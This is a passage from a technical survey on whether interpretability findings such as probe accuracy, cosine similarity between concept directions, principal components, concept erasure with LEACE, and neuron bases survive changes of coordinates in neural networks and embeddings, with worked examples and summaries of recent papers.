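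They also define a distance between models that does give a guarantee. For each token, they rescale both models' log-probabilities by how much that token's log-odds against a reference token vary across inputs, then measure how much the gap between the rescaled values varies across inputs. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and tokens exchanged. The distance is the largest of all these numbers and two lightly weighted terms that compare the scales. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. This dissimilarity compares vectors of log-odds, so it does not depend on the coordinates. The bound is loose. With 768 dimensions, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065.

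Their experiments used small image and synthetic classifiers. Two training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Similar performance therefore doesn't imply similar vectors. However, the two runs didn't have nearly equal outputs, since the divergence between them was about 1.1. The vectors also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes. On synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other in both outputs and vectors.

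The follow-up by Nielsen and colleagues (2026) addresses probes more directly, using the logit distance, which is the root mean square difference between two models' scores after centring them across tokens. If a linear probe reads a concept exactly from one model, the best probe on the other has an error of at most a constant times the square of this distance. The constant depends on how one writes the probe in terms of token vectors. A small KL divergence also bounds the logit distance when no probability falls below some τ, but the factor is 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

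They tested this by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified images of birds into 33 species, and linear probes could also read off attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but probes on them found the attributes only slightly more often than chance. Students trained on score differences kept much more of this information, and the better version came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's attribute accuracy. So a probe's success on one model may not carry over to another that performs the task equally well. These experiments used image models with ten-dimensional vectors, so whether this happens between large language models is an open question.

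### Penalties, principal components and small samples

Even for a single model, a probe's accuracy can depend on the coordinates because of how the probe is fitted. Many researchers add an L2 penalty, proportional to the squared length of w, to stop the probe from fitting noise. If we shrink one coordinate of the context vectors tenfold, the probe needs ten times the weight on it to give the same score, and the penalty for that weight rises a hundredfold. The penalised probe may then make little use of a coordinate that it relied on before. Yao and colleagues note that only isometries, which preserve distances, are sure to leave such a probe unaffected. Researchers can avoid the problem by instead penalising the variance of the probe's score over the data, which doesn't depend on the coordinates.

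Keeping only the leading principal components before fitting the probe may remove a property that varies little. The first stage of SVCCA has the same problem.

Small samples create a different problem by making the invariant claim uninformative, though still true. If a model has 768 dimensions and the context vectors of 500 sentences are linearly independent, the equations w·f(x) = label have a solution for any labels, even random ones. A linear probe can therefore read any labelling perfectly on those sentences, in every coordinate system. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for the same reason, agreement between models becomes trivial on small samples under similarity measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps.

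Testing a probe on new sentences shows whether it has only memorised its training labels, but it doesn't fully restore invariance. With so few examples, many different probes fit the training labels perfectly but give different predictions on new text. Choosing among them requires a rule, and common rules, such as taking the shortest w, depend on the metric, so the reported test accuracy does too. Avoiding this requires many more examples than dimensions, or a selection rule that does not use lengths.

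### Erasing a concept without choosing a metric

To test whether a model relies on a concept, researchers sometimes erase it from the vectors and observe the effect, trying to change as little else as possible. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) shows that linear erasure can meet this goal without a choice of metric, even though measuring the size of a change seems to require one.

LEACE looks for an affine map, x → Px + c, after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean vector, or equivalently when no coordinate covaries with the class labels. Many maps achieve this. LEACE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change, and the same map is optimal under every inner product.

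A small example shows why the best linear eraser doesn't depend on the metric. Suppose the data have mean zero, the two coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. A linear eraser must remove that difference, so its output can depend only on x₂, giving the form (x₁, x₂) → (ax₂, bx₂). The best a minimizes the squared error in predicting x₁ from x₂, so it equals their covariance divided by the variance of x₂, which is 1. The best b is also 1, because it leaves the second coordinate unchanged. We can choose a and b separately, so giving the first coordinate ten times the weight in the metric doesn't change either value. The optimal map is (x₁, x₂) → (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1 under the dot product. Setting x₁ to zero also erases the concept, but its mean squared change is 2.

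The same argument works in general. Any squared length is a weighted sum of squared linear readings of a vector, and the LEACE map makes the error in each reading as small as possible, so the weights don't matter. For a concept with two classes and invertible covariance matrix Σ, the map is

x → x − δ · [(Σ⁻¹δ)·(x − μ)] / [(Σ⁻¹δ)·δ],

where μ is the overall average and δ the difference between the class averages. The formula subtracts a displacement, δ, by an amount that a probe, Σ⁻¹δ, reads off. Each transforms in its own way, so erasing and then changing coordinates gives the same result as doing them in the opposite order.

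In general, the LEACE map is not an orthogonal projection in the model's own coordinates. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of erasing a concept by steering gives the same result as LEACE when the data have mean zero and are white (variance 1 in every direction). Otherwise, the results can differ.

An erasure experiment can now avoid an arbitrary choice that might have determined its result. The map still depends on the data used to estimate the averages and covariances. It also removes only what linear classifiers can detect, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept.

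### Being readable and being used

A probe's accuracy is invariant, but that doesn't mean the model uses what the probe reads. In the three-token example, a probe can read the first coordinate perfectly even though changing that coordinate never affects an output. When the diversity condition holds, this can't happen at the last layer, because every direction there affects the log-odds of some pair of tokens. But those tokens may have nothing to do with the concept, and at earlier layers some directions may not affect the output at all.

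Belrose and colleagues used a method called LEACE to erase part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT at a time, then measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. Erasure had only a mild effect until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. An older erasure method had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions while LEACE removed 17, so much of that effect may come from damage to other information.

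The LEACE paper then erased part of speech at every layer of several larger models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of the concept depended heavily on the method. The increase under LEACE is good evidence that the model relies on something linearly related to part of speech, though LEACE also alters any other feature whose average differs between nouns and verbs. In three of the four Pythia models, loss after erasure was higher than for a predictor that uses only word frequencies. A model that merely lacked grammatical categories should do better than that, so the erasure probably disrupted other computations too.

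The reverse inference also fails, because a property that no linear probe can detect can still affect predictions. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, so that no linear classifier could detect it, and then trained a new classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell only from 0.198 to 0.158. Erasure makes the average vectors for men and women equal overall but not within each profession, so a profession classifier can still pick up the remaining differences.

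## Do cosine similarity and orthogonality between concept directions mean anything?

Researchers mostly compare concept directions by cosine similarity. They tend to read a cosine near 1 as a sign that two concepts are related, and a cosine near 0 as a sign that the model represents them separately. In the toy model, applying one matrix changed the angle between the gender and language directions from 90 to 45 degrees without changing any output. The same outputs are compatible with every angle except 0 and 180 degrees.

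### Two proofs about angles

Both proofs use the fact that for any two lists of n independent vectors, v₁, …, vₙ and p₁, …, pₙ, with n at most d, some invertible matrix A sends each vᵢ to pᵢ. To construct A, we extend each list to a basis. A linear map can send the members of a basis anywhere, so we let A send the first basis to the second, member by member. A is invertible because the second list is also a basis.

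Let u and v be two independent directions, and let θ be any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. Choose unit vectors p and q with angle θ between them. They don't lie on one line, so they are independent, and some invertible A takes u to p and v to q, which makes the angle between the two directions θ. In the toy model, the matrix with rows (1, cos θ) and (0, sin θ) does this. It leaves the gender direction at (1,0) and moves the language direction to (cos θ, sin θ). For θ = 60 degrees, the context vector (2,1) becomes (2,0), and the log-odds of French against English are still 2 × 0.5 = 1.

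The second proof shows that we can make any d independent directions orthonormal at once, so that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If we take the coordinate axes as the pᵢ and let V be the matrix whose columns are the d directions, then A = V⁻¹, because V⁻¹V is the identity matrix, whose columns are the axes.

A cannot set every angle independently. Parallel vectors stay parallel, and at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in any coordinate system. Once A fixes the lengths of d independent vectors and the angles between them, all other angles are determined. For example, if A makes u and v orthonormal, u + v is at 45 degrees to both.

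### Neighbours, clusters, components and projections

Suppose the vectors for "cat", "dog" and "car" are independent. One choice of A gives "cat" a cosine of 0.9 with "dog" and 0 with "car", and another swaps the two numbers. The outputs therefore don't determine the nearest neighbour of "cat".

Clusters based on cosine similarity can also change under an invertible map. For any grouping of up to d linearly independent vectors, some invertible map A gives pairs in the same group a cosine of 0.9 and all other pairs a cosine of 0. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used cosines to sort the vectors of one model, Qwen3-8B, into 30 groups. Those vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so all 1,036 can easily be independent. If they are, one invertible map would produce a different set of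 30 groups, and another would make all the vectors orthogonal and leave no groups. However, the vectors come from inside the network, where the architecture may not be able to absorb every such map. The paper's probing results don't depend on the grouping. Vectors built without the stories in one language still separated the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly in that language.

We can choose an A that gives the data equal variance in every direction, so that there is no leading principal component. If we then stretch the transformed data along any one direction, that direction becomes the leading component.

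Projecting out a direction is a common way to remove a concept from a model's vectors. Orthogonal projection replaces x with

x − s (s·x)/(s·s),

where s is the direction to remove. The formula uses s in two roles. It is the displacement that we subtract, and it is also the probe that determines how much to subtract. These two kinds of vector transform differently, so the result depends on the coordinates.

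In the toy model, the steering vector for gender is s = (1,0) and the context vector is (2,1). Projecting s out of the context vector gives (0,1), which brings the gender log-odds to 0 and leaves the language log-odds at 1. In the coordinates from the first example, where the angle was 45 degrees, the steering vector is (1,−1) and the context vector is (2,−1). Projection now subtracts 1.5 times the steering vector and gives (0.5,0.5). The gender log-odds are 0.5, so some of the concept remains. Projecting out the gender probe (1,0) instead gives (0,−1). This removes gender completely but moves the language log-odds from 1 to −1, so a French word goes from 2.7 times as likely as its English counterpart to 0.37 times as likely.

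We can avoid this by using a separate steering vector s and probe w:

x − s (w·x)/(w·s).

With s = (1,−1) and w = (1,0), this formula gives (0,1) in the new coordinates. The log-odds are then 0 for gender and 1 for language, the same as after projection in the original coordinates. LEACE uses a formula of the same form and computes both s and w from the data.

### From word embeddings to recommender systems

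This criticism of cosines predates today's language models and also applies to word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which assign each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that these methods train two sets of vectors, one for words and one for contexts, and that the training objective depends only on the products between the two sets. Any invertible matrix can therefore be applied to the word vectors without changing the objective, as long as its inverse is applied to the context vectors. But researchers judge the embeddings by cosines, which stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

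Carrington and colleagues counted how much freedom this mismatch leaves. An invertible d × d matrix has d² free entries, but rotations and overall scaling don't change cosines. Excluding them leaves d(d+1)/2 − 1 free parameters, which is 295,295 for d = 768. That is a large number, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, so nobody could set all their cosines at will.

Carrington and colleagues also measured how much the choice of coordinates matters on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The cosines of published word2vec vectors had a rank correlation of 0.700 with the human ratings. Rescaling the 300 coordinates, which the training objective permits, raised this to 0.797. For GloVe vectors, it rose from 0.601 to 0.679. These gains show that embeddings with equal training scores can differ noticeably on such a test, but not that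 the rescaled vectors are better, because they tuned the 300 scaling factors on the same test they reported. Most random rescalings of the GloVe vectors lowered the correlation. This suggests that the coordinates found by training are better than a random choice, even though both have the same training score.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied a case that has an exact solution. Recommender systems often start from a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. A matrix factorisation model approximates X by XPQᵀ, where P and Q have one row per item and k columns. Each row of Q is an item's vector, each row of XP is a user's vector, and their dot product predicts how much the user will like the item.

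Let D be any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. Replacing P with PD and Q with QD⁻¹ gives

(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PDD⁻¹Qᵀ = PQᵀ,

so every prediction stays the same. D plays the role of A here, restricted to stretching the coordinates. Training usually adds a penalty on large numbers to avoid fitting noise. If the penalty applies to the product PQᵀ, it doesn't change either, and all these solutions are equally good. But the cosine between two items changes, because D⁻¹ stretches some coordinates of their vectors more than others.

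When k equals the number of items, the best solution can be written as P = Q = VS, where V is a square matrix with orthonormal rows and S is diagonal. Choosing D = S turns the item vectors into the rows of V, so the cosine between any two different items is zero. Steck and colleagues call this "quite a bizarre result", since each item is similar only to itself. This is a case of the second proof above, with as many independent vectors as dimensions.

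If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, which doesn't change the cosines, so they are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of meaning. They simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and the item cosines looked very different under three permitted rescalings and under the separate penalty. They suggest either training on cosines directly or comparing users by their predicted scores in XPQᵀ. These scores don't depend on the rescaling D, but comparing them by cosine still involves choosing to give every item equal weight.

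### Does training on normalised vectors remove the freedom?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the rescaling argument but blames the training objective. On this view, cosines are arbitrary only when someone trains a model on dot products and computes cosines afterwards. Keeping every item vector at length 1 during training would prevent the rescaling, because stretching the coordinates would change those lengths. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the result still depends on which rescaling D the training run produced.

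The idea is sound, but the proof has a gap. Bouhsine argues that if a diagonal map other than the identity keeps every item vector at length 1, then the vectors must have zeros in each coordinate that the map stretches or shrinks. But stretching one coordinate can make up for shrinking another. For example, the vectors (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 are orthogonal and have length 1. If we multiply the first coordinate by √(1+t) and the second by √(1−t), for some t between 0 and 1, both vectors still have length 1, because (1+t)/2 + (1−t)/2 = 1, but their cosine changes from 0 to t.

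This becomes harder with more items, because each item adds one equation that the map must satisfy. For diagonal maps, d items in sufficiently varied directions rule out everything but the identity. But a language model's final layer allows any invertible matrix, and ruling out all of them except rotations and reflections takes d(d+1)/2 sufficiently varied vectors. For d = 768, that is 295,296 vectors, about six times the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Even if all of GPT-2's token vectors had length 1, that would not determine the cosines between them.

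Normalising the context vectors as well would restrict the allowed changes of basis much further, because the number of contexts is practically unlimited. If the contexts are varied enough, only rotations and reflections remain. Bouhsine's best examples normalise both sets of vectors. CLIP, for instance, learns to match images with captions using a training loss computed from the cosines between their vectors, so those cosines are part of what the model computes.

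Standard language models don't work like this. GPT-2's input token vectors, which it also uses as output vectors, have an average length of 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so they don't lie on a sphere (Luisto 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*). Bouhsine concedes that cosines are unreliable in deep networks where several training techniques each affect the scaling.

Requiring every vector to have length 1 can make cosines definite, but only because the designer has already chosen a metric: "length 1" here means length 1 under the dot product. The designer could instead require every vector to lie on some fixed ellipsoid. A linear map turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, so both constraints allow the same outputs, but the ordinary cosines would differ.

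### How much do cosines change in trained networks?

The proofs allow extreme changes, but a milder one can also alter which images are nearest neighbours. Cain's invertible map changed cosines in the digits network by only 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map, and found an average overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Cain describes this as about 28 percent of neighbours changing, but the figure is closer to 16 percent, because two lists of ten with this overlap share about 8.4 members.

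A second experiment used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and varied the strength of the map. Cain measured strength by the condition number, the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction divided by the smallest. At a condition number of 1, the map is a rotation or reflection, apart from an overall scale, and the cosines stay the same. At 20, the mean change in cosine was only 0.08, but the nearest neighbour changed for about 37 percent of the images. Small changes can alter the ranking because many candidates have almost the same cosine. In both experiments, the map left the predictions unchanged, apart from rounding errors of about 0.00001 in the scores.

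A condition number of 20 is not extreme. Many researchers routinely whiten hidden vectors. In the digits network, the variance of these vectors ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 depending on the direction, and the matrix that whitens them therefore has a condition number of about 49.

These experiments don't show that the original architecture could have produced the transformed vectors. Many hidden layers end by replacing negative numbers with zero. Multiplying their outputs by a general matrix gives some negative coordinates, which no setting of that layer's weights could produce. The transformed network gives the same outputs as the original but has an extra linear layer. Cain also notes that the networks were small, and that a transformer's residual pathways and normalisation layers may restrict which maps are natural.

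### What does near-orthogonality show?

In high dimensions, two random directions are usually almost orthogonal. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with the other is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) works this out for 384 dimensions, where the typical cosine is 0.051 and the typical angle is within about 3 degrees of a right angle. For 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.016.

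We would therefore expect a cosine of 0.02 between two concept directions if they were unrelated, but also if the researcher had estimated both of them badly. The calculation concerns random directions, not meaning, so it does not support the conclusion in *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) that in high dimensions almost all pairs of representations are "semantically independent by default". The result of the calculation also depends on the metric, because directions that are evenly spread under one inner product are bunched together under another.

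Real vectors often don't follow this baseline. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input token vectors in 13 models. The average would be close to zero if the vectors pointed in random directions, but it was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, 0.53 in DistilBERT and 0.02 in RoBERTa-base. A cosine of 0.3 between two tokens is therefore about average in the smallest GPT-2 but far above average in RoBERTa-base. For output token vectors, the average is also arbitrary, because adding the same long enough vector b to all of them brings their cosines close to 1 without changing any probability. This shift doesn't change the differences between token vectors.

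Subtracting the average from a set of vectors also changes the baseline for their cosine similarity. If n vectors of equal length add up to zero, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n−1). For three vectors this is −0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. A researcher who centres a small set of concept vectors will therefore find negative cosines whether or not the concepts are opposites.

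There is also a theoretical argument for expecting orthogonality, which is that a model needs it to keep features from interfering with each other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show what this argument actually requires. Suppose a model's vector is a sum z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and rᵢ is its representation vector. A probe wᵢ should recover zᵢ. Applied to the sum, it gives

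zᵢ (wᵢ·rᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (wᵢ·rⱼ), summed over the other features j.

Reading feature i with a linear probe wᵢ works if wᵢ·rᵢ is close to 1 and wᵢ·rⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j, where rᵢ and rⱼ are the features' representation vectors. These conditions don't restrict the angle between two representation vectors, which can point in similar directions if the probes compensate.

Their Proposition 9 gives an extreme example. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors r* and w*. For some number λ, set

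rᵢ = cᵢ + λr*,  wᵢ = cᵢ + λw*.

The products wᵢ·rⱼ are then almost the same as cᵢ·cⱼ, so each probe still recovers its feature. With λ = 3, the cosine between two different representation vectors is about 0.9, and the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe is about 0.1. Someone reading these cosines in the usual way would conclude that the model barely distinguishes its features and that each probe has little to do with its feature.

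Proposition 11 rules this out when the vectors are short. If no representation vector or probe is longer than γ and the recovery error is at most ε, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, the two vectors line up and different features become orthogonal. In the example with λ = 3, the vectors have length √10 ≈ 3.2, so the bound is only about 0.1.

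But length also depends on the metric. Suppose the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal, and we choose coordinates in which displacements shrink tenfold along r* and stretch tenfold along w*. Probes change in the opposite way, so the vectors become cᵢ + 0.3r* and cᵢ + 0.3w*. These coordinates describe the same features with the same readouts, since every product wᵢ·rⱼ is unchanged. But the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its own probe rises from 0.1 to 0.92, and the cosine between different representation vectors falls from 0.9 to 0.08.

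### Measuring interference instead of angles

The products wᵢ·rⱼ suggest a better way to test whether two concepts are independent. Instead of asking for the angle between the gender and language directions, we can steer gender and see whether the language readout changes. If v₁ is the steering vector for the first concept, and w₁ and w₂ are the probes for the two concepts, then

(w₂·v₁)/(w₁·v₁)

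is the change in the second readout when steering raises the first by one unit. Both products are the same in all coordinates. In the toy model, steering gender leaves the language readout unchanged whether the two directions are at 90 degrees or at 45. To compare different pairs of concepts, we can express each readout in standard deviations over a stated set of texts.

This measure can also detect asymmetric effects, such as when steering language shifts gender but steering gender leaves language unchanged. A cosine can't capture this asymmetry because it is a single number for the pair.

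The steering vector has to come from a fixed procedure, such as a difference of averages. If the probes are independent, some vector always moves one readout without changing the other, so finding one by search would show very little. The choice of texts also matters, because if the French texts mention more women than the English ones do, the difference of averages will shift the gender readout as well. Later layers are nonlinear, so the researcher has to run the steered model and measure the effect on its output.

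Cosines may still predict such effects in the coordinates a model happens to have, but the evidence is mixed. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examined emotion directions in a speech model and built each direction twice, from different speakers. The two versions of "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". The emotions with margins this small were the ones that steering failed to produce. The cosine between two estimates of the same direction is also a much better baseline than 1/√d, because it accounts for estimation error. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of two samples' difference vectors and the similarity of the steering strengths at which the target concept first appeared.

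### Two recent conclusions that rest on cosines

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares two vectors for each of many mathematical concepts. The concept vector is the average activation on texts about the concept, minus the average over all concepts. The writing vector is the direction that most strongly raises the score of the concept's name. In models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the cosine between the two vectors was between −0.08 and 0.11. Gangloff concludes that the two are nearly orthogonal for mathematical concepts but not for emotions, where the cosine averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger.

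The concept vector is a displacement, but the writing vector is a gradient, so it transforms like a probe. Therefore, only their unnormalised dot product is independent of the metric. This product is the rate at which adding the concept vector raises the score of the name.

Gangloff also measured the effect directly, by adding each concept vector and ranking all tokens by how much their log-probability rose. In the larger model, the name of an emotion had a median rank between 20 and 40, while the name of a technical mathematical concept ranked between 16,000 and 29,000. So the main finding still holds when restated in terms of this effect. Adding an emotion vector promotes the emotion's name, while adding a mathematical concept vector hardly promotes the concept's name. Across 48 mathematical concepts, a higher cosine went with a better (lower) rank, with a correlation of −0.85 in the larger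 model, so the cosine was a useful proxy for the product in these coordinates.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vectors for fear and anxiety had high cosine similarity, as did those for joy and excitement, while those for joy and sadness pointed in opposing directions. The first principal component of the vectors accounted for 26 percent of their variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The researchers concluded that the vectors encode meaningful emotional structure.

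Cosines and principal components both depend on the metric, and the claim here is hard to weaken to one that doesn't. "Some linear readout tracks pleasantness" does not depend on the metric, but the comparison covered only 45 emotions, so this weaker claim has the same problem as a probe fitted to too few sentences. The agreement with human ratings still needs an explanation, because badly distorted coordinates would not show it. One possibility is that training favours coordinates in which ordinary cosines work. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the result as a sanity check and expect that a simple embedding model applied to the same stories might show similar structure.

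Sofroniew and colleagues also ran steering experiments that don't depend on cosine similarity or orthogonality. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These effects would be the same in any coordinates, provided the vectors transform along with the activations. Comparing the sizes of the two effects is less secure, because they scaled all the vectors to the same length, and whether two vectors have the same length depends on the coordinates.

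## Are neurons and other coordinates fixed by the architecture?

The emotion vectors, like most vectors that researchers compare, come from inside the network, where the identifiability theorem does not apply. The neighbouring weights there have to undo any change of coordinates, and which changes they can undo depends on where the researcher takes the vectors (the reading point).

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks that read this vector and add to it. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the block's neurons.

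### Neurons: reordering and rescaling

Suppose the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let z be the list of numbers that enter the neurons. We can change the first weight matrix so that the neurons receive Mz instead, for some invertible M. The second weight matrix can undo this if there is a matrix N with

ReLU(Mz) = N ReLU(z) for every z.

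The i-th number on the left is ReLU(mᵢ·z), where mᵢ is the i-th row of M, and its slope changes where mᵢ·z = 0. On the right, slopes change only where some coordinate of z is zero, so the two sides can agree only if mᵢ has a single nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because if it were negative, making the matching coordinate of z negative and all others zero would give a positive number on the left and zero on the right. Since M is invertible, no two rows have their nonzero entry in the same column. M can therefore only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

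Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out these groups of allowed matrices for several activation functions. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, the allowed matrices only reorder the neurons. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that the allowed matrices for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also combine a reordering with a rescaling. Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for ReLU: if every allowed matrix maps a finite set of directions to itself, those directions must lie along the neuron axes. This result gives a precise meaning to the claim that the architecture singles out the neuron axes, which many researchers call a privileged basis.

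Researchers tested the theory on small image classifiers. They transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLUs, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

A claim such as "some neuron in this layer responds only to French text" therefore passes the test. The 417 in "neuron 417" is just a label, and rescaling can change whether neuron 417 fires more strongly than neuron 418.

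Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product,

SiLU(m·h) × (n·h),

where h is the vector the block reads, m and n are the neuron's two lists of weights, and SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron adds this number times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Multiplying n by any nonzero number and dividing the output vector by the same number changes nothing downstream. The number can be negative, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention. But its two signs still correspond to two different sets of texts, and a sum of two such neurons is not in general a neuron of this form, so the axes remain special.

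### The residual stream: rotation

In many recent models, each block first applies RMS normalisation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list it among the operations of Llama 3. It divides the residual vector r by the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals |r|/√d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. (Implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which the following argument ignores.)

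We can absorb the gains into the weight matrix W that reads the result, by multiplying its columns by them and setting the gains to 1. The block then reads

W(√d r/|r|).

Now take any rotation or reflection Q. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by Q, including the input token vectors, and replace every reading matrix W with WQᵀ. The stream now holds Qr. Since |Qr| = |r| and QᵀQ is the identity, each block reads

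WQᵀ(√d Qr/|Qr|) = W(√d r/|r|),

which is what it read before. It computes the same activations and adds Q times its old output, so the stream still holds Q times its old value after the block. The same Q has to serve at every layer, because each layer adds to what earlier ones wrote. Godfrey and colleagues state this condition for networks with residual connections in general.

Doubling every vector written to the stream also changes nothing, because normalisation removes the factor. If the residual vectors point in enough directions, the only linear maps that work are rotations, reflections and their multiples. Any other matrix M changes the length of a residual vector r by a factor, |Mr|/|r|, that depends on the direction of r. The reading weights can undo M, but not a factor that varies from one token to the next.

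So the claim "coordinate 417 of the residual stream encodes language" fails the test, but a cosine between two steering vectors there passes it. Whether the optimiser still favours some residual coordinates is a question about training. Scherbakov and colleagues found clusters of concept vectors in Qwen3-8B. If those vectors come from the residual stream, the clusters are a definite property of the stream, because Qwen3 uses RMS normalisation and its weights therefore can't absorb a map that would regroup the vectors. The concepts in a cluster might still be unrelated.

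GPT-2 uses an older version, layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. The rotations must therefore preserve the line along (1,1,…,1). GPT-2 also uses the same token vectors for input and output. Absorbing the final gains would make the two sets differ, so the rewritten model would no longer have exactly GPT-2's form.

### Queries and keys: almost anything

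Each head in an attention block computes a query q from the current token's residual vector and a key k from each earlier token's. The score q·k determines how strongly the head attends to that earlier token. For any invertible matrix Λ, we can replace q with Λq and k with Λ⁻ᵀk without changing any score, because the matrices cancel as they do between context vectors and token vectors at the last layer. The replacement can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are not determined by what the model computes.

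Many models restrict this freedom by using rotary position encoding. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. An allowed change of coordinates must commute with all these rotations, so it cannot mix pairs and can only rotate and rescale within each pair. Yao and colleagues derive this group of allowed changes. For a head with 128 coordinates, the restriction reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

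That is still enough to change cosines. For example, in a head with two pairs of coordinates, the keys (1,0,1,0) and (1,0,−1,0) are orthogonal. Multiplying the first pair by 3 in every key and dividing it by 3 in every query leaves all scores the same at all positions, but the keys become (3,0,1,0) and (3,0,−1,0). Their dot product is 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8.

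This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens, so Yao and colleagues object to the explanation of why it works, though they do not dispute that it does. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))² over the queries that occur. This is the mean squared change in attention score from swapping one key for the other, and it is the same in all coordinates.

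A head also computes value vectors, which carry the information it passes on. Any invertible linear map can be applied to these vectors without changing the head's output, even with rotary encoding, because the encoding does not act on them and the head's output matrix can undo the map.

| Reading point | Changes the weights can absorb | Example of what survives |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | which texts activate a neuron |
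| Gated neurons | the same, and changes of sign | which texts drive a neuron to either extreme |
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | rotations, reflections and one overall scale | cosines, ratios of lengths |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | any invertible matrix | attention scores |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | rotation and rescaling of each pair | attention scores, angles within one pair |
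| Values | any invertible matrix | what the head adds to the residual stream |

### What the final normalisation fixes

Models with RMS normalisation usually apply it once more just before scoring the tokens. The context vector f(x) is then normalised, which restricts the choice of the matrix A in the identifiability theorem. The derivation below combines that theorem with the formula for normalisation and does not appear in the works cited here.

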